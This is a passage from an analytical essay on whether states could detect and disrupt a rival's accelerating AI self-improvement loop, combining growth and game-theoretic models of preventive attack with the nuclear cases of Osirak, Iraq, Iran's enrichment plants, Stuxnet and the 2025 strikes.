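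These studies measure research effort by counting people who publish papers in a field, which misses unpublished work and changes in how good the researchers are. They also cover years when compute was growing quickly, so some of what looks like a return to human effort may have come from having more chips. If so, the estimates of *r* are too high for a loop on fixed hardware, which wouldn't get that help.

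Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, separates two kinds of improvement that the simple model combines. AI can become able to do a larger share of research tasks, or it can do the same tasks with less compute. Efficiency gains alone can't keep progress accelerating, because the tasks that still need people eventually limit it. New abilities alone can't either, because the same chips have to cover more tasks and so do less of each. Progress keeps accelerating only if both kinds of return are above 1.

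Tadepalli estimates the return from new abilities at 3.45 and the return from efficiency at 1.07, with a range from 0.45 to 2.52. Progress kept accelerating in 49 per cent of the simulations. The greatest uncertainty is the current rate of efficiency progress, on which published estimates differ by a factor of ten. Progress accelerated indefinitely in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, and in 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest. Researchers who study this rate full time disagree widely about it, so a foreign intelligence service is unlikely to know it for a company whose records it has to steal.

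### Whether experiments need more chips

Tadepalli's model leaves out the compute that researchers need for experiments. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that a software-only loop couldn't keep accelerating if experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs. It is uncertain whether experiments do have to grow, because researchers can already predict the behaviour of large models from very small ones and may get better at it.

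Eth and Davidson reply that in the past, better algorithms have also reduced the compute that experiments need. This helps less than it seems to, because the same algorithms make the large training runs more efficient. If experiments must stay a fixed fraction of the size of those runs, the same hardware can run no more of them than before. A better reply is that AI that chose its experiments well would need fewer of them.

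If compute does limit the loop, a watching state has more time to respond because the loop runs more slowly. The state might also get some warning, because the developer has a reason to buy more chips or take them away from its customers. If compute doesn't limit the loop, it runs fast and leaves little trace outside the company, so the state has less time and less warning.

### Days, months or years

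According to Hendrycks and Khoja, David Abecassis of MIRI thinks a recursion could take only days to weeks, while they expect months to years. In the growth model, Abecassis's timeline would require a much faster start than today's pace. For ten doublings to fit into two weeks with *r* at 1.2, the first would have to take about two and a half days, which is nearly sixty times today's pace. Even if *r* were 2, the loop would have to start about twenty times faster than today.

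A shortage of researchers wouldn't rule out such a loop. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10^13 tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write) each day, and that a model uses about 500,000 of them on a task that takes a human researcher one working day. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million human researchers. The true number could be ten times higher or lower, and the estimate assumes that OpenAI would use all those chips for research and that expert-level AI would cost no more to run than today's systems. Leading companies now employ thousands of human researchers. If a company with 2,000 of them added 20 million automated ones, its workforce would grow ten-thousandfold. Even if the rate of progress rose only with the square root of the workforce, it would be a hundred times faster.

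But researchers also have to wait for results. Chan and colleagues note that training a large model can take three months or more. A developer can avoid some of this delay by repeatedly improving an existing model or finding faster ways to train, though nobody knows how far either approach can go. A loop lasting days or weeks would have to get nearly all its gains without training a large model from scratch.

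Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, argues that modellers have neglected this waiting time, which Ord calls the generation time of the loop. In many standard models, progress reaches infinity by a particular date. Few people believe this could literally happen, but it makes the loop look as if it must end in a sudden leap. Ord shows that progress can run away like this only if the generation time falls towards zero quickly enough. For instance, if the first cycle took two years and each later one took half as long as the last, infinitely many cycles would fit into four years. If no cycle can take less than, say, a month, at most 48 fit into four years, however much each one achieves.

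An AI system can rewrite the software tools around it in seconds, but Ord expects those gains to run out quickly if the model underneath stays the same. Improvements to pretraining take months, and new generations of chip-making equipment can take decades. Ord thinks the most likely pattern is a period of acceleration, as machines replace people in each improvement cycle, followed by steady growth at a much faster rate and eventually a plateau. In an interview with Robert Wiblin in July 2026, Ord said that AI improving itself probably won't set off an intelligence explosion.

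Months therefore seem more likely than days, and Hendrycks and Khoja have the better argument here. But their conclusion that rivals would have plenty of time to disrupt a loop doesn't follow, because a five-month response could easily be too slow for a loop that lasts months. Ord also warns that even a steady tenfold speed-up would be dangerous, because it would fit a decade of progress into each year.

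Another way to judge the time available is to count the generations of improvement a rival could complete. During a five-month response, it could complete only one or two if each needed a new three-month training run, but ten if most of the gains came from two-week cycles of further training on an existing model. Ord recommends that governments require laboratories to report their generation times.

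### Recognising a loop that has begun

Suppose that a watching state does get a view inside. It would still have to distinguish a loop that was accelerating from one that was merely fast. Li and colleagues calculate how long this would take for an ideal observer, who sees every improvement at the moment it arrives. In their model improvements arrive at random, and in a real acceleration they arrive more and more often. For an error rate of 5 per cent, the number of improvements that the observer has to see is about

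3.2 / *ℓ*^(2/3)

where *ℓ* measures how much each improvement speeds up the arrival of the next. Suppose each one makes the software 10 per cent better. With *b* = 1 and *r* = 1.2, *ℓ* is about 0.019, and the observer needs to see around 45 improvements. By then the software is about seventy times better than when the loop began. In the 270-day example, that happens around day 210, which leaves two months to respond.

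A sudden jump in the pace of research is much easier to detect than a gradual acceleration. Under the same assumptions, about ten improvements would be enough to show that research had tripled in speed, and an observer would see them in about two months, leaving time for a five-month response. An intelligence service should therefore look for a change in the overall pace of research rather than wait for proof that the pace is still rising. Davidson and Houlden's gradual handover would make even a change in pace harder to detect, because it would not cause a sudden jump.

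Real observers are in a much worse position. Li and colleagues note that such observers see papers, experiments and new models, but have incomplete records of which results held up. They also can't count on becoming more certain as time passes. Even if an observer knew every number in the model exactly, the uncertainty about the time left would stay just as large relative to that time.

Ord reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. Whether progress becomes explosive depends on the whole future course of the loop, so no measurement over a limited period can prove or disprove that it will. Growth of 10 per cent one month, 20 the next and 30 the month after looks like the start of an explosion, but the same pattern can continue forever without one. A government that waited for certainty would therefore never act, but treating every burst of progress as an explosion would mean attacking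 rivals who weren't making a dash.

### Fewer chips to find and destroy

Better software also makes the threatened attack less effective. If a developer's software becomes eight times better, it can do its old work on one-eighth of the chips. To push it back to where it started, an attacker would have to destroy the other seven-eighths. In general, the fraction that the attacker must destroy is

1 − 1/*S*

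where *S* is how many times better the software has become since the loop began. After five doublings the fraction is about 97 per cent, and after ten it is 99.9 per cent. A company that began with a million chips could then lose all but a thousand of them and still do as much AI work as it did at the beginning.

This shortens the warning time, which ends when an attack can no longer undo the lead. If the attacker could count on destroying 90 per cent of its rival's chips, it could return the rival to its starting point only until the rival's software became ten times better, a little over three doublings into the loop. If automation tripled the pace of research, the software would reach that point in about 135 days at *r* = 1.2 and 185 days at *r* = 0.8. If automation made research ten times faster, it would take about 40 and 55 days. Only the 185-day case is long enough for a five-month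 response, and only if the attacker notices the loop within about five weeks.

The calculation probably overstates how well the rival would recover, because some algorithms work well only at large scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025), which Chan and colleagues cite, gives evidence that the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, brings large gains with a lot of compute and relatively small ones with little. A developer left with a tenth of its hardware might therefore lose more than nine-tenths of its effective compute. Its research would also slow sharply after the attack, which might be enough for an attacker who only wanted to buy time.

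But destroying chips doesn't destroy the code or the weights if the company has copies elsewhere. The buildings that hold a million chips are hard to hide, but a thousand chips would take up only part of an ordinary commercial data centre. Satellite images couldn't show which data centre held them, so the attacker would need a source inside the company to find them.

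## A model of attack under poor sight

A government with no source inside a rival's laboratory has to guess whether the rival is making a dash for advanced AI. Political scientists studied this problem well before the current concern about AI, because secret nuclear weapons programmes pose it too.

### Why hidden work can bring a mistaken attack

Theories of preventive war have often started from a rival whose growing economy is making it stronger, as Russia's was before 1914. In *Known Unknowns*, Debs and Monteiro (2014) point out that most large and rapid shifts in power come instead from military investments, which a government chooses to make. A threat might stop a government from building a weapon, though it can't stop economic growth.

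In the model, a rival decides whether to invest in new military power, and a watching state decides whether to attack. The political scientist David Lake explains on the blog Duck of Minerva that an investment takes time to produce usable strength, which gives the watching state a chance to strike. The watching state would most like the rival to hold back, but it prefers a war now to facing a stronger rival later. The rival cannot make a binding promise to hold back.

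If the watching state can see every investment, there is peace. The rival knows that any build-up would bring an attack before the new weapons were ready, so it doesn't invest, and the watching state has no reason to attack.

If the rival can invest in secret, there is no such stable outcome. If the watching state never attacks, the rival gains by building quietly and revealing the weapons once they are finished. But if the rival is building, the watching state should attack. If an attack is certain, the rival has no reason to build, but then the watching state has no reason to attack, and without that threat the rival gains by building again. Each side has to guess what the other will do, and sometimes the watching state attacks a rival that has built nothing. Debs and Monteiro add that the more effective preventive war is, the more likely it is to hit a state that isn't arming, because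 an effective attack is worth launching on weaker suspicion. Their main example is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003.

A software-only loop closely resembles the model's hidden investment, because a developer chooses to start it and it produces results only later, largely out of outsiders' sight. The model's assumption that a state would go to war to stop a rival from growing stronger fits less well, because the United States and China both have nuclear weapons and either might accept a stronger rival to avoid a war.

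### When silence doesn't reassure

A small example with invented numbers shows how much depends on the quality of intelligence. Let *K* be what an attack would cost the watching state, including retaliation, and let *L* be what it would lose if the rival's dash succeeded. Assume for now that an attack always works. If the probability of a dash is *p*, waiting costs the state *p* × *L* on average and attacking costs it *K*, so it attacks when

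*p* > *K*/*L*

If a successful dash would do five times as much harm as an attack, the state attacks whenever it thinks the probability of a dash is above 20 per cent.

The state starts with some suspicion that its rival is making a dash, based on things like the rival's speeches and ambitions. Its intelligence service then looks for a dash and either raises an alarm or reports nothing. If the rival is holding back, the service has a 10 per cent chance of raising a false alarm.

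In 100 situations where the state's initial suspicion of a dash is 30 per cent, 30 are real dashes. A good intelligence service, which detects 80 per cent of dashes, raises an alarm in 24 of the 30 and in 7 of the other 70. After an alarm, the probability of a dash is 24 out of 31, or 77 per cent, and the state attacks. Without an alarm, the probability is 6 out of 69, or 9 per cent, and the state waits.

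A poor intelligence service detects only 30 per cent of dashes. It stays silent in 21 of the 30 dashes and in 63 of the 70 innocent cases, so after silence the probability of a dash is still 21 out of 84, or 25 per cent. That is above the bar for attacking, so the state attacks even with no evidence of a dash. Since it would also attack after an alarm, it attacks in all 100 situations, 70 of them innocent, just as it would without an intelligence service.

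If the initial suspicion is 10 per cent, the same poor service produces a different failure. When it raises no alarm, the probability falls to 8 per cent, so the state waits and misses 70 per cent of dashes. When it raises an alarm, the probability rises to 25 per cent, and the state attacks. But of every 100 such rivals, the alarms come from 3 that are dashing and 9 that are not, so three in four attacks hit a state that was not dashing.

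| The service detects | State ignores even an alarm | State attacks only after an alarm | State attacks even after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of dashes | suspicion below 3% | 3% to 53% | above 53% |
| 30% of dashes | suspicion below 8% | 8% to 24% | above 24% |

Evidence affects the decision only in the middle column, and poor sight makes the range of suspicion in that column much narrower. With the poor service, the state waits for evidence when its suspicion is 20 per cent but attacks without it at 25 per cent, a rise that one hostile speech might cause.

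The state could keep looking. If each round of collection were independent of the last, three rounds that found nothing would lower its suspicion from 30 to 17 per cent, and the state would wait. But at two months a round, as in the earlier made-up example, three rounds would take six months, longer than the fastest loops in the growth model. The rounds probably wouldn't be independent either. A service with no source on the right team this spring is likely to have none in the summer, so a second round that finds nothing would add little evidence.

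In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that a long, ambiguous approach to advanced AI raises the risk of miscalculation, so faster development could make the world more stable. The example partly supports this, because each month of ambiguity is another chance for suspicion to cross the 24 per cent line. But faster development also leaves less time to collect evidence, so it helps only if the watching state would have learned nothing from more time.

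Attacks may also fail. If an attack stops a dash only half the time, the probability of a dash that justifies attacking doubles to 40 per cent, and the state with the poor intelligence service attacks only after an alarm. This is Debs and Monteiro's point in reverse. In AI, better software steadily reduces what an attack on chips can achieve. This could discourage later attacks, but it also gives a state that expects its attack to work this month and fail in six months a strong reason to strike now, when its evidence is weakest.

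### What the rival stands to lose

Now consider the rival's choice. Let *G* and *m* again be its gain from a successful dash and the chance that the watching state misses it, and let *S* be what the rival loses, compared with holding back, if the state catches and stops it. Dashing is then worth *mG* − (1 − *m*)*S*. The rival does better by holding back when

1 − *m* > *G*/(*G* + *S*)

The left side is the chance that the rival is caught and stopped. If the rival could lose as much as it could gain, the watching state has to stop more than half of all dashes. If the rival could lose only a tenth as much as it could gain, the state has to stop more than 91 per cent.

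Rehman and colleagues and David Abecassis both objected to MAIM, arguing that sabotage would leave a rival only slightly worse off than restraint would. If so, *S* in the formula is close to zero, so the state would have to stop nearly every dash.

The strength of the objection depends on the kind of attack. Covert tampering that delays the rival by only a few weeks does make *S* tiny. Bombing a data centre makes *S* larger, because the centre also served customers, and perhaps the army, and takes years to replace. A rival that had held back would still have the data centre.

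The objection also gets stronger as the prize grows. A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that the enormous advantage of being first turns a stalemate into a race, in which each side would rather launch an unsafe system than let the other deploy first. In the formula, fear of the other side's victory has the same effect as a larger *G*, because a state that holds back can no longer count on keeping what it has. But a government that thought it would probably lose control of a superintelligence would set *G* low, and modest threats might then be enough to deter it.

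Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM relies on disruption rather than punishment, so it matters little whether the rival regrets trying. That is a fair reply about a single attempt. But if failure does the rival little harm, it will try again, and disruption without deterrence then requires nearly perfect sight every time. If the watching state has an independent 80 per cent chance of stopping each attempt, the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.8³, or 49 per cent. If its chance of stopping each attempt is only 30 per cent, the figure is 97 per cent.

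MAIM's ladder offers another way out, because its top rungs threaten things the rival values apart from AI, which makes *S* larger. False alarms limit how far this can go, because with *f* again the false alarm rate, holding back is worth −*fS*. The rival then prefers to hold back when

*S*/*G* > *m*/(1 − *m* − *f*)

(The version in the first section assumed that an innocent rival loses as much as one whose dash is sabotaged. Here the innocent rival loses only *S*, since it had no prize within reach.) With perfect sight the right-hand side is zero, so any penalty will deter. The service that detects 80 per cent of dashes needs a penalty worth 0.29 times the prize. The service that detects 30 per cent needs one worth 3.5 times the prize. If the prize is superintelligence, it is hard to think of a penalty that large short of a major war.

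So Rehman and colleagues and Abecassis are right if the watching state sees its rival's progress poorly, but mostly wrong if it sees it well. In *Promoting Stability*, Mazarr, one of the RAND group, also doubts that the threat of such attacks would deter AI progress, particularly for a side that could win the race quickly. In the formula, that side has a high *m*.

### When each side anticipates the other

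So far, the example has treated the watching state's suspicion as a given number. A sensible state would base its suspicion on whether the rival had a reason to dash, and the rival would know this. To work out the consequences, the example keeps the same invented numbers and assumes that the rival stands to lose as much as it could gain.

With the good service, attacking after every alarm would be more than enough to deter the rival. But if the rival never dashed, every alarm would be false and the state would stop acting on them, which would make dashing worthwhile again. The two sides therefore settle on a mix in which the rival dashes about 3 per cent of the time and the state acts on about two-thirds of its alarms. Because real dashes are so rare, four in five attacks still hit a rival that is not dashing, but the state attacks in only about 8 situations out of 100.

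With the poor service there is no such balance. The penalty would need to be 3.5 times the prize, but it only equals the prize, so the rival prefers to dash as long as the state sometimes does not attack when the service reports nothing. The state can work this out, so it attacks every time. The rival then loses the same whether it dashes or holds back, so the threat gives it no reason to hold back.

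Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Attacking the unknown weapons of a potential bomb builder*, reached a similar result with a richer model of nuclear weapons. In their model, the watching state has an intelligence system whose accuracy both sides know, and the rival can avoid an attack by opening its facilities to show that it has no bomb. Some rivals would lose little by doing this, but others would find it so humiliating, at home or abroad, that they would accept an attack instead. The watching state can't tell which kind it faces.

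The watching state is less willing to attack when its intelligence is highly accurate, even if the evidence points to a bomb. This is because a rival that expects its work to be noticed seldom builds a bomb, so an alarm is more likely to be false.

Jelnov and colleagues also found an outcome they call tragic. The rival doesn't build a bomb, the intelligence system correctly reports this, the rival refuses to open its facilities, and the watching state attacks anyway. It attacks because it knows its system is sometimes wrong, and because the rival could be refusing either out of pride or to hide a bomb. An innocent AI laboratory would often refuse too, since opening itself to foreign inspectors could give away the algorithms that make it valuable.

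They contrast their model with an earlier one by Baliga and Sjöström (2008), in which ambiguity can protect the weaker state because the stronger state wants to attack only if its opponent does not yet have the weapon. Each model could fit a different stage of a dash. During the dash, a watching state would want to attack if it believed the dash was happening. After the dash had succeeded, an attack might be suicidal, so a rival that had nearly finished would gain by seeming to have finished already. This gives the watching state another reason to distrust what it hears late in a race.

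All of these models treat the quality of intelligence as fixed. Jelnov and colleagues say a fuller version would let the watching state invest in better intelligence and the rival invest in hiding. The models also leave out most bargaining. Delaney, in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, thinks uncertainty raises the risk of war partly because rivals find it harder to agree without common knowledge of each other's strength. He expects the problem to grow if developers keep their best models internal for longer, though he thinks a few well-placed spies would largely solve it.

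### RAND's models of the race

Researchers at RAND have modelled the race itself. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, imagine two countries pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace people in most or all economically and militarily important mental work. Each country chooses a normal pace or a faster, riskier one without knowing the other's choice. The winner receives *A* and the other country a smaller amount, *B*. If either goes fast, both pay a cost *c* for the added danger. A country that keeps to the normal pace while the other speeds up wins with probability *x*, which is below one half. Each country is better off speeding up, whatever the other does, when

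(½ − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

If *A* = 100, *B* = 20 and *x* = ¼, the left side is 20. When *c* is 10, two cautious countries get 60 each, but either could get 70 by speeding up alone, so both speed up and get 50. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's best choice leaves both worse off than if both had been cautious. When *c* is 30, speeding up alone brings only 50, and mutual caution is stable as long as each country expects the other to be cautious.

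Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries know all these numbers and agree on them, and leave incomplete information for later work. With *c* at 30, a country should stay cautious only while it thinks the chance that the other is speeding up is below one third. Suppose its initial estimate is 40 per cent, and its intelligence service, which raises a false alarm 10 per cent of the time when the other country is not speeding up, reports no acceleration. If the service detects 80 per cent of accelerations, the estimate drops to 13 per cent and the country stays cautious. If the service detects only 30 per cent, the estimate drops to 34 per cent and the country speeds up. Two countries that both prefer caution can therefore end up racing because neither can see that the other is holding back.

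They also study a version with many rounds, any of which might bring AGI and end the game. If each country threatens to speed up permanently once the other does, caution can last, provided that AGI is unlikely to arrive soon and steady progress is better for both than an all-out race. Abraham and colleagues note that such punishments can work only if countries can detect that their rivals aren't cooperating. The timing condition is just as important, because a software-only loop would make the end of the game seem near, and a threat about future rounds does little to deter a country that expects no more of them.

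*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models sabotage between the United States and China. In the simplest version, both countries would grow fastest by cooperating, but each does better by sabotaging the other whether or not the other cooperates, so both do it. Root then adds repeated play, pre-emptive strikes and "wonder weapons" that AGI might make possible, and each addition makes the situation less stable. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root includes dangers that build up for everyone, such as misuse or loss of control.

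If sabotage is the better choice whatever the other side does, intelligence about the other side can't affect the decision. This resembles the state in the worked example that attacks after silence, and it is most plausible for attacks that do the attacker little harm. If covert tampering would harm the state using it only 2 per cent as much as a rival's successful dash would, tampering is worthwhile whenever the chance of a dash is above 2 per cent. At a suspicion of 30 per cent, even the state with the good intelligence service would go ahead after silence, since it still sees a 9 per cent chance of a dash. States would then use the lowest rungs of MAIM's ladder against every rival they seriously suspected. These rungs, which states are most willing to use, would deter least, because a rival that expects tampering in any case has no reason to hold back to avoid it.

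### How likely an attack is

If a strike on a nuclear-armed rival, at the top of the ladder, would do the state 80 per cent as much harm as losing the race, the state attacks only if it thinks the probability of a dash is above 80 per cent. If it starts with a suspicion of 30 per cent, an alarm from the good service raises the probability only to 77 per cent, so it does not attack. This keeps the peace, but a rival that knows the numbers can also ignore the threat.

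This is broadly consistent with what Burdette and Demelash (2025) concluded from three scenarios in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They judge war over AGI unlikely in absolute terms, and think a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop somebody else from getting one.

A later version of the paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, keeps the same findings. The newsletter Import AI quotes its four key variables: the expected shift in power, how well preventive strategies would work, their cost, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. In the example, the expected shift and the belief that conflict is inevitable both affect *L*, and the cost is *K*. According to the paper, attack is most likely when leaders expect explosive growth, decisive military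 advantages, rapid change and a lasting benefit from being first.

The model's finding about monopolies is awkward for MAIM, which relies mainly on the country that is behind to make the threat. The finding makes sense within the model, because a country that already has AGI would probably expect its attack to work better and cost less. That country may also see its rival's progress more clearly, because it has just been through the process and knows what to look for, while a country that is behind has to recognise something it has never done.

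Uncertainty can also make war less likely. *Peaceful Uncertainty* argues that earlier models overpredict war because they assume that states know how power will shift. When states in its model must estimate the shift from past and present strength, and revise the estimate as they go, shifts in power still cause wars, but less often. In the worked example, suppose the watching state sees only an even chance that a successful dash would give the rival a decisive lead. Its expected loss halves, the bar doubles to 40 per cent, and the state with the poor service no longer attacks after silence.

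The watching state's reason to attack therefore depends on what it is unsure about. It has a reason to wait if it doubts that superintelligence would change the balance of power, but if it is convinced of the change and can't see whether its rival is dashing for superintelligence, it has a reason to attack. *Superintelligence Strategy* and other warnings about a decisive lead may push governments from the first kind of uncertainty to the second, more dangerous kind, whether or not the warnings are correct. Rendall and colleagues describe another dangerous kind, in which a state enters a confrontation without knowing that a secret cyberattack has already compromised its systems, and both sides expect to win.

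### Two exercises with human players

Formal models assume leaders who calculate well. Simulation games put people in their place, usually with more confusion and less arithmetic.

Intelligence Rising is the longest-running game about an AI race. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on 43 games of it, almost 200 hours of play, held between September 2020 and July 2024. In the structured version, four teams represent two states and two multinational technology companies. On each turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions and divides its research effort among branches of a "technology tree", which shows which AI advances depend on others. The game tracks each team's budget and its soft, hard and cyber power.

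All the teams commit to their moves without knowing what the others are doing that turn, and the facilitator then resolves the moves together. This puts the players in much the same position as the two countries in the model by Abraham and colleagues, which can't see each other's current move but can react on the next one. A real government might go without that information for far longer than a turn, and it would have no facilitator to work out the consequences.

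The game's facilitators saw AI races destabilise the simulated world. Players often negotiated international agreements, which then came under strain, and cybersecurity proved critical. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that companies in the game usually ended up racing, and that they stressed safety to governments but often gave it lower priority internally. Governments that thought they were falling behind sometimes used military action to keep the leader from deploying transformative AI. MAIM predicts this behaviour, but Burdette and Demelash find the opposite, that the leader is more likely to attack.

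TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes an exercise in Paris with twelve former officials, academics and AI researchers. Within an hour, the American team had blocked all chip exports to China to slow its progress, though nobody had detected a dash for advanced AI. The moderator announced that the ban had raised the risk of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where the most advanced chip factories are.

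This evidence is limited because it comes from the recollections of three senior facilitators of a game they designed partly to teach people about the catastrophic risks of AI. Players who bomb a data centre in the game also suffer no real losses. The games show that intelligent people can persuade themselves to attack, but not how often a government would.

RAND's exercises dealt with a narrower question, how the US government should respond to AGI. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on a series built around a scenario called Two Moonshots. The participants' advice depended on how much time they thought was left to act, which depended on what each of them took AGI to mean. Those who believed AGI would give a lasting advantage to whoever developed it first wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required the government to bypass its usual procedures.

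People working from the same scenario disagreed about the deadline because they disagreed about what they were looking at, and better spying alone wouldn't have fixed that. Governments also use their usual procedures to check evidence, so bypassing them would shorten the response time but probably raise the false alarm rate. The participants most certain of the danger were also the least inclined to wait for those checks.

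## Iraq and Iran: attacks on nuclear programmes that were only partly seen

States have sometimes attacked real nuclear programmes, as the models describe. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* surveys the cases in which countries bombed nuclear facilities or considered it, and finds that such attacks are relatively rare. Most of the recorded attacks were on Iraq and Iran. In both countries the attackers knew some parts of the programme very well and other parts hardly at all.

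### Osirak, 1981

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a research reactor that French engineers were building near Baghdad. Israel had years of warning, because Iraq had bought the reactor openly in the 1970s. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a UN body which checks that states use nuclear material peacefully, was also inspecting the site. Israel struck before the fuel went in, since bombing a working reactor could have spread radioactive material.

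Israel knew where Iraq's Osirak reactor was and roughly when it would start, but could only guess what Iraq meant to do with it. The reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium for a bomb, and if Iraq had tried, France would probably have noticed and cut off the fuel.

Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* uses new Iraqi sources to assess the strike's effects. The strike forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route, but it also set off a secret weapons programme that had not existed before. Although the programme was very inefficient, Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability ten years later.

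Nobody can know what Iraq would have done without the strike, since it was at war with Iran and might have started a secret programme anyway. The strike's effect on what outsiders could see is clearer. Before it, the most worrying part of Iraq's nuclear work was in one building full of French engineers. Afterwards, Iraqi staff worked in secret at many sites. The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* warns that an attack can both push a programme underground and give the attacker a false sense of security.

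Israel's strike on a Syrian reactor in 2007 is the best counterexample. Israel had photographs from inside the building, the reactor was the core of the project, and nobody has found evidence that Syria built another.

### What inspectors found in 1991

When the United States and its allies went to war with Iraq in January 1991, their target list included two nuclear sites. UN inspectors later identified more than twenty, sixteen of them main facilities, according to the Gulf War Air Power Survey, the US Air Force's study of the campaign.

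Intelligence services had missed so much partly because they were looking for the wrong equipment. Iraq had put much of its effort into electromagnetic separation, which uses huge magnets to sort uranium atoms by weight. The United States had abandoned the method after the Second World War because it was so wasteful, and few analysts expected anybody to revive it. Iraq also did some of the secret work at Tuwaitha, the complex where Osirak had stood, close to buildings that IAEA inspectors visited regularly. (The Soviet Union hid biological weapons work in civilian plants on a much larger scale.)

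Six weeks of bombing left much of Iraq's nuclear programme intact. An Iraqi engineer who defected after the war revealed that the programme used magnets to enrich uranium. In June 1991 inspectors photographed the magnets on trucks leaving a military base while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots.

Outsiders therefore had almost no warning of a programme that had grown for a decade. It ended because Iraq invaded Kuwait and lost the war that followed, not because anybody detected it in time. Outsiders could see much more after the war, but only because the ceasefire terms obliged Iraq to admit inspectors, who stayed until 1998.

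### The invasion of 2003

In October 2002 American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Inspectors returned the next month. On 7 March 2003 the IAEA's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the UN Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The United States and its allies invaded Iraq two weeks later.

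The inspectors were right. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country for the occupying powers, concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and destroyed its chemical stockpile the same year. In 2005 a commission appointed by President George W. Bush found that US intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all of their pre-war judgements about Iraqi weapons.

The earlier miss helped cause this false alarm. The commission wrote that analysts shaken by their errors of 1991 were determined not to underestimate Iraq again. In terms of the worked example, the discoveries of 1991 raised their suspicion so far that a report that found nothing could no longer lower it below the bar for attacking.

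Iraq added to the confusion. The Iraq Survey Group concluded that Saddam Hussein wanted Iran to think Iraq might still have such weapons, so he could not fully reassure Washington without also reassuring Tehran. The invasion, Debs and Monteiro's main example, comes close to the outcome that Jelnov and colleagues call tragic, except that Iraq had grudgingly let the inspectors in.

Even the mistaken American estimate put an Iraqi bomb years away, so there was still time. The occupation then gave the United States a nearly complete view of Iraq's programmes, but it also meant a long war.

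### How Iran's enrichment plants became known

Uranium for a bomb is usually about 90 per cent uranium-235, an isotope that makes up less than 1 per cent of natural uranium. Centrifuges, tall cylinders that spin uranium gas at great speed, raise this share a little at a time. A plant links thousands of them in groups called cascades.

In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group in exile publicly identified a large underground plant under construction at Natanz. American intelligence already knew of it. Iran began enriching uranium there in 2006, so outsiders had about four years' warning. In September 2009 the American, British and French leaders revealed another plant, dug into a mountain at Fordow, which their intelligence services had watched for several years. Iran had told the IAEA about it only days earlier, apparently because it had learned that the plant had been discovered. Iran began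 enriching there more than two years later.

Intelligence services did well in both cases. Digging halls and building thousands of machines takes years, which gave them time, and they could compare what they learned with inspectors' reports. *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, 2025) describes an IAEA inquiry into Iran's secret work that ran from 2002 to 2015 and again from 2019, yet left questions open about material Iran had never declared.

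### Stuxnet

Stuxnet, malicious software that security researchers discovered in June 2010, attacked the centrifuges at Natanz. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither government has officially admitted responsibility.

Stuxnet spread to many computers but did harm only where it found specific equipment. According to the security company Symantec, it searched for industrial controllers connected to at least 33 frequency converters, the devices that set a motor's speed, made by one Finnish and one Iranian company. It then waited, recorded normal readings and played them back to the operators while it pushed the centrifuges far above their normal speed and later slowed them almost to a stop. Part of the code matched the layout of the cascades at Natanz, which had 164 centrifuges each.

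To write the sabotage code, the attackers had to know the make of the plant's controllers, the arrangement of its centrifuges and the speed at which they would break. David Sanger of the New York Times reported that the attackers first planted a program that sent back a map of the plant's controls, and that they tested the sabotage code on centrifuges of the same type. They also needed a way to get the code into the plant, which had no internet connection.

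The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington group that tracks nuclear programmes, estimated that Stuxnet wrecked about 1,000 of Iran's roughly 9,000 centrifuges in late 2009 and early 2010. The estimate rests largely on IAEA inspectors' counts of the machines in place, and it is uncertain because Iran's early centrifuges often broke down without sabotage.

Estimates of the delay differ more. Officials in the Obama administration told Sanger that the whole sabotage campaign had set Iran back eighteen months to two years. Sceptics reply that Natanz's output of enriched uranium kept rising through 2010, which makes a setback of months easier to defend than one that long.

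Stuxnet did little to reduce what outsiders could see of Iran's nuclear programme, because inspectors kept visiting and counting centrifuges. Later covert attacks reduced it more. In December 2020, days after an attack killed Iran's leading nuclear weapons scientist, its parliament passed a law restricting inspections. The law was also meant to force the lifting of sanctions. When saboteurs hit a centrifuge workshop at Karaj in June 2021, they damaged IAEA cameras, and Iran refused for months to let the agency replace them. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), inspectors have had no access since February 2021 to the workshops that make and test centrifuges, so they cannot say how many Iran has.

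### The strikes of June 2025

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, and on 22 June the United States bombed the nuclear sites at Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan. The attackers had unusually good information about Iran's nuclear material. The IAEA estimated that Iran had 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium when the attacks began, including 440.9 kg enriched to 60 per cent, of which its inspectors had verified 432.9 kg.

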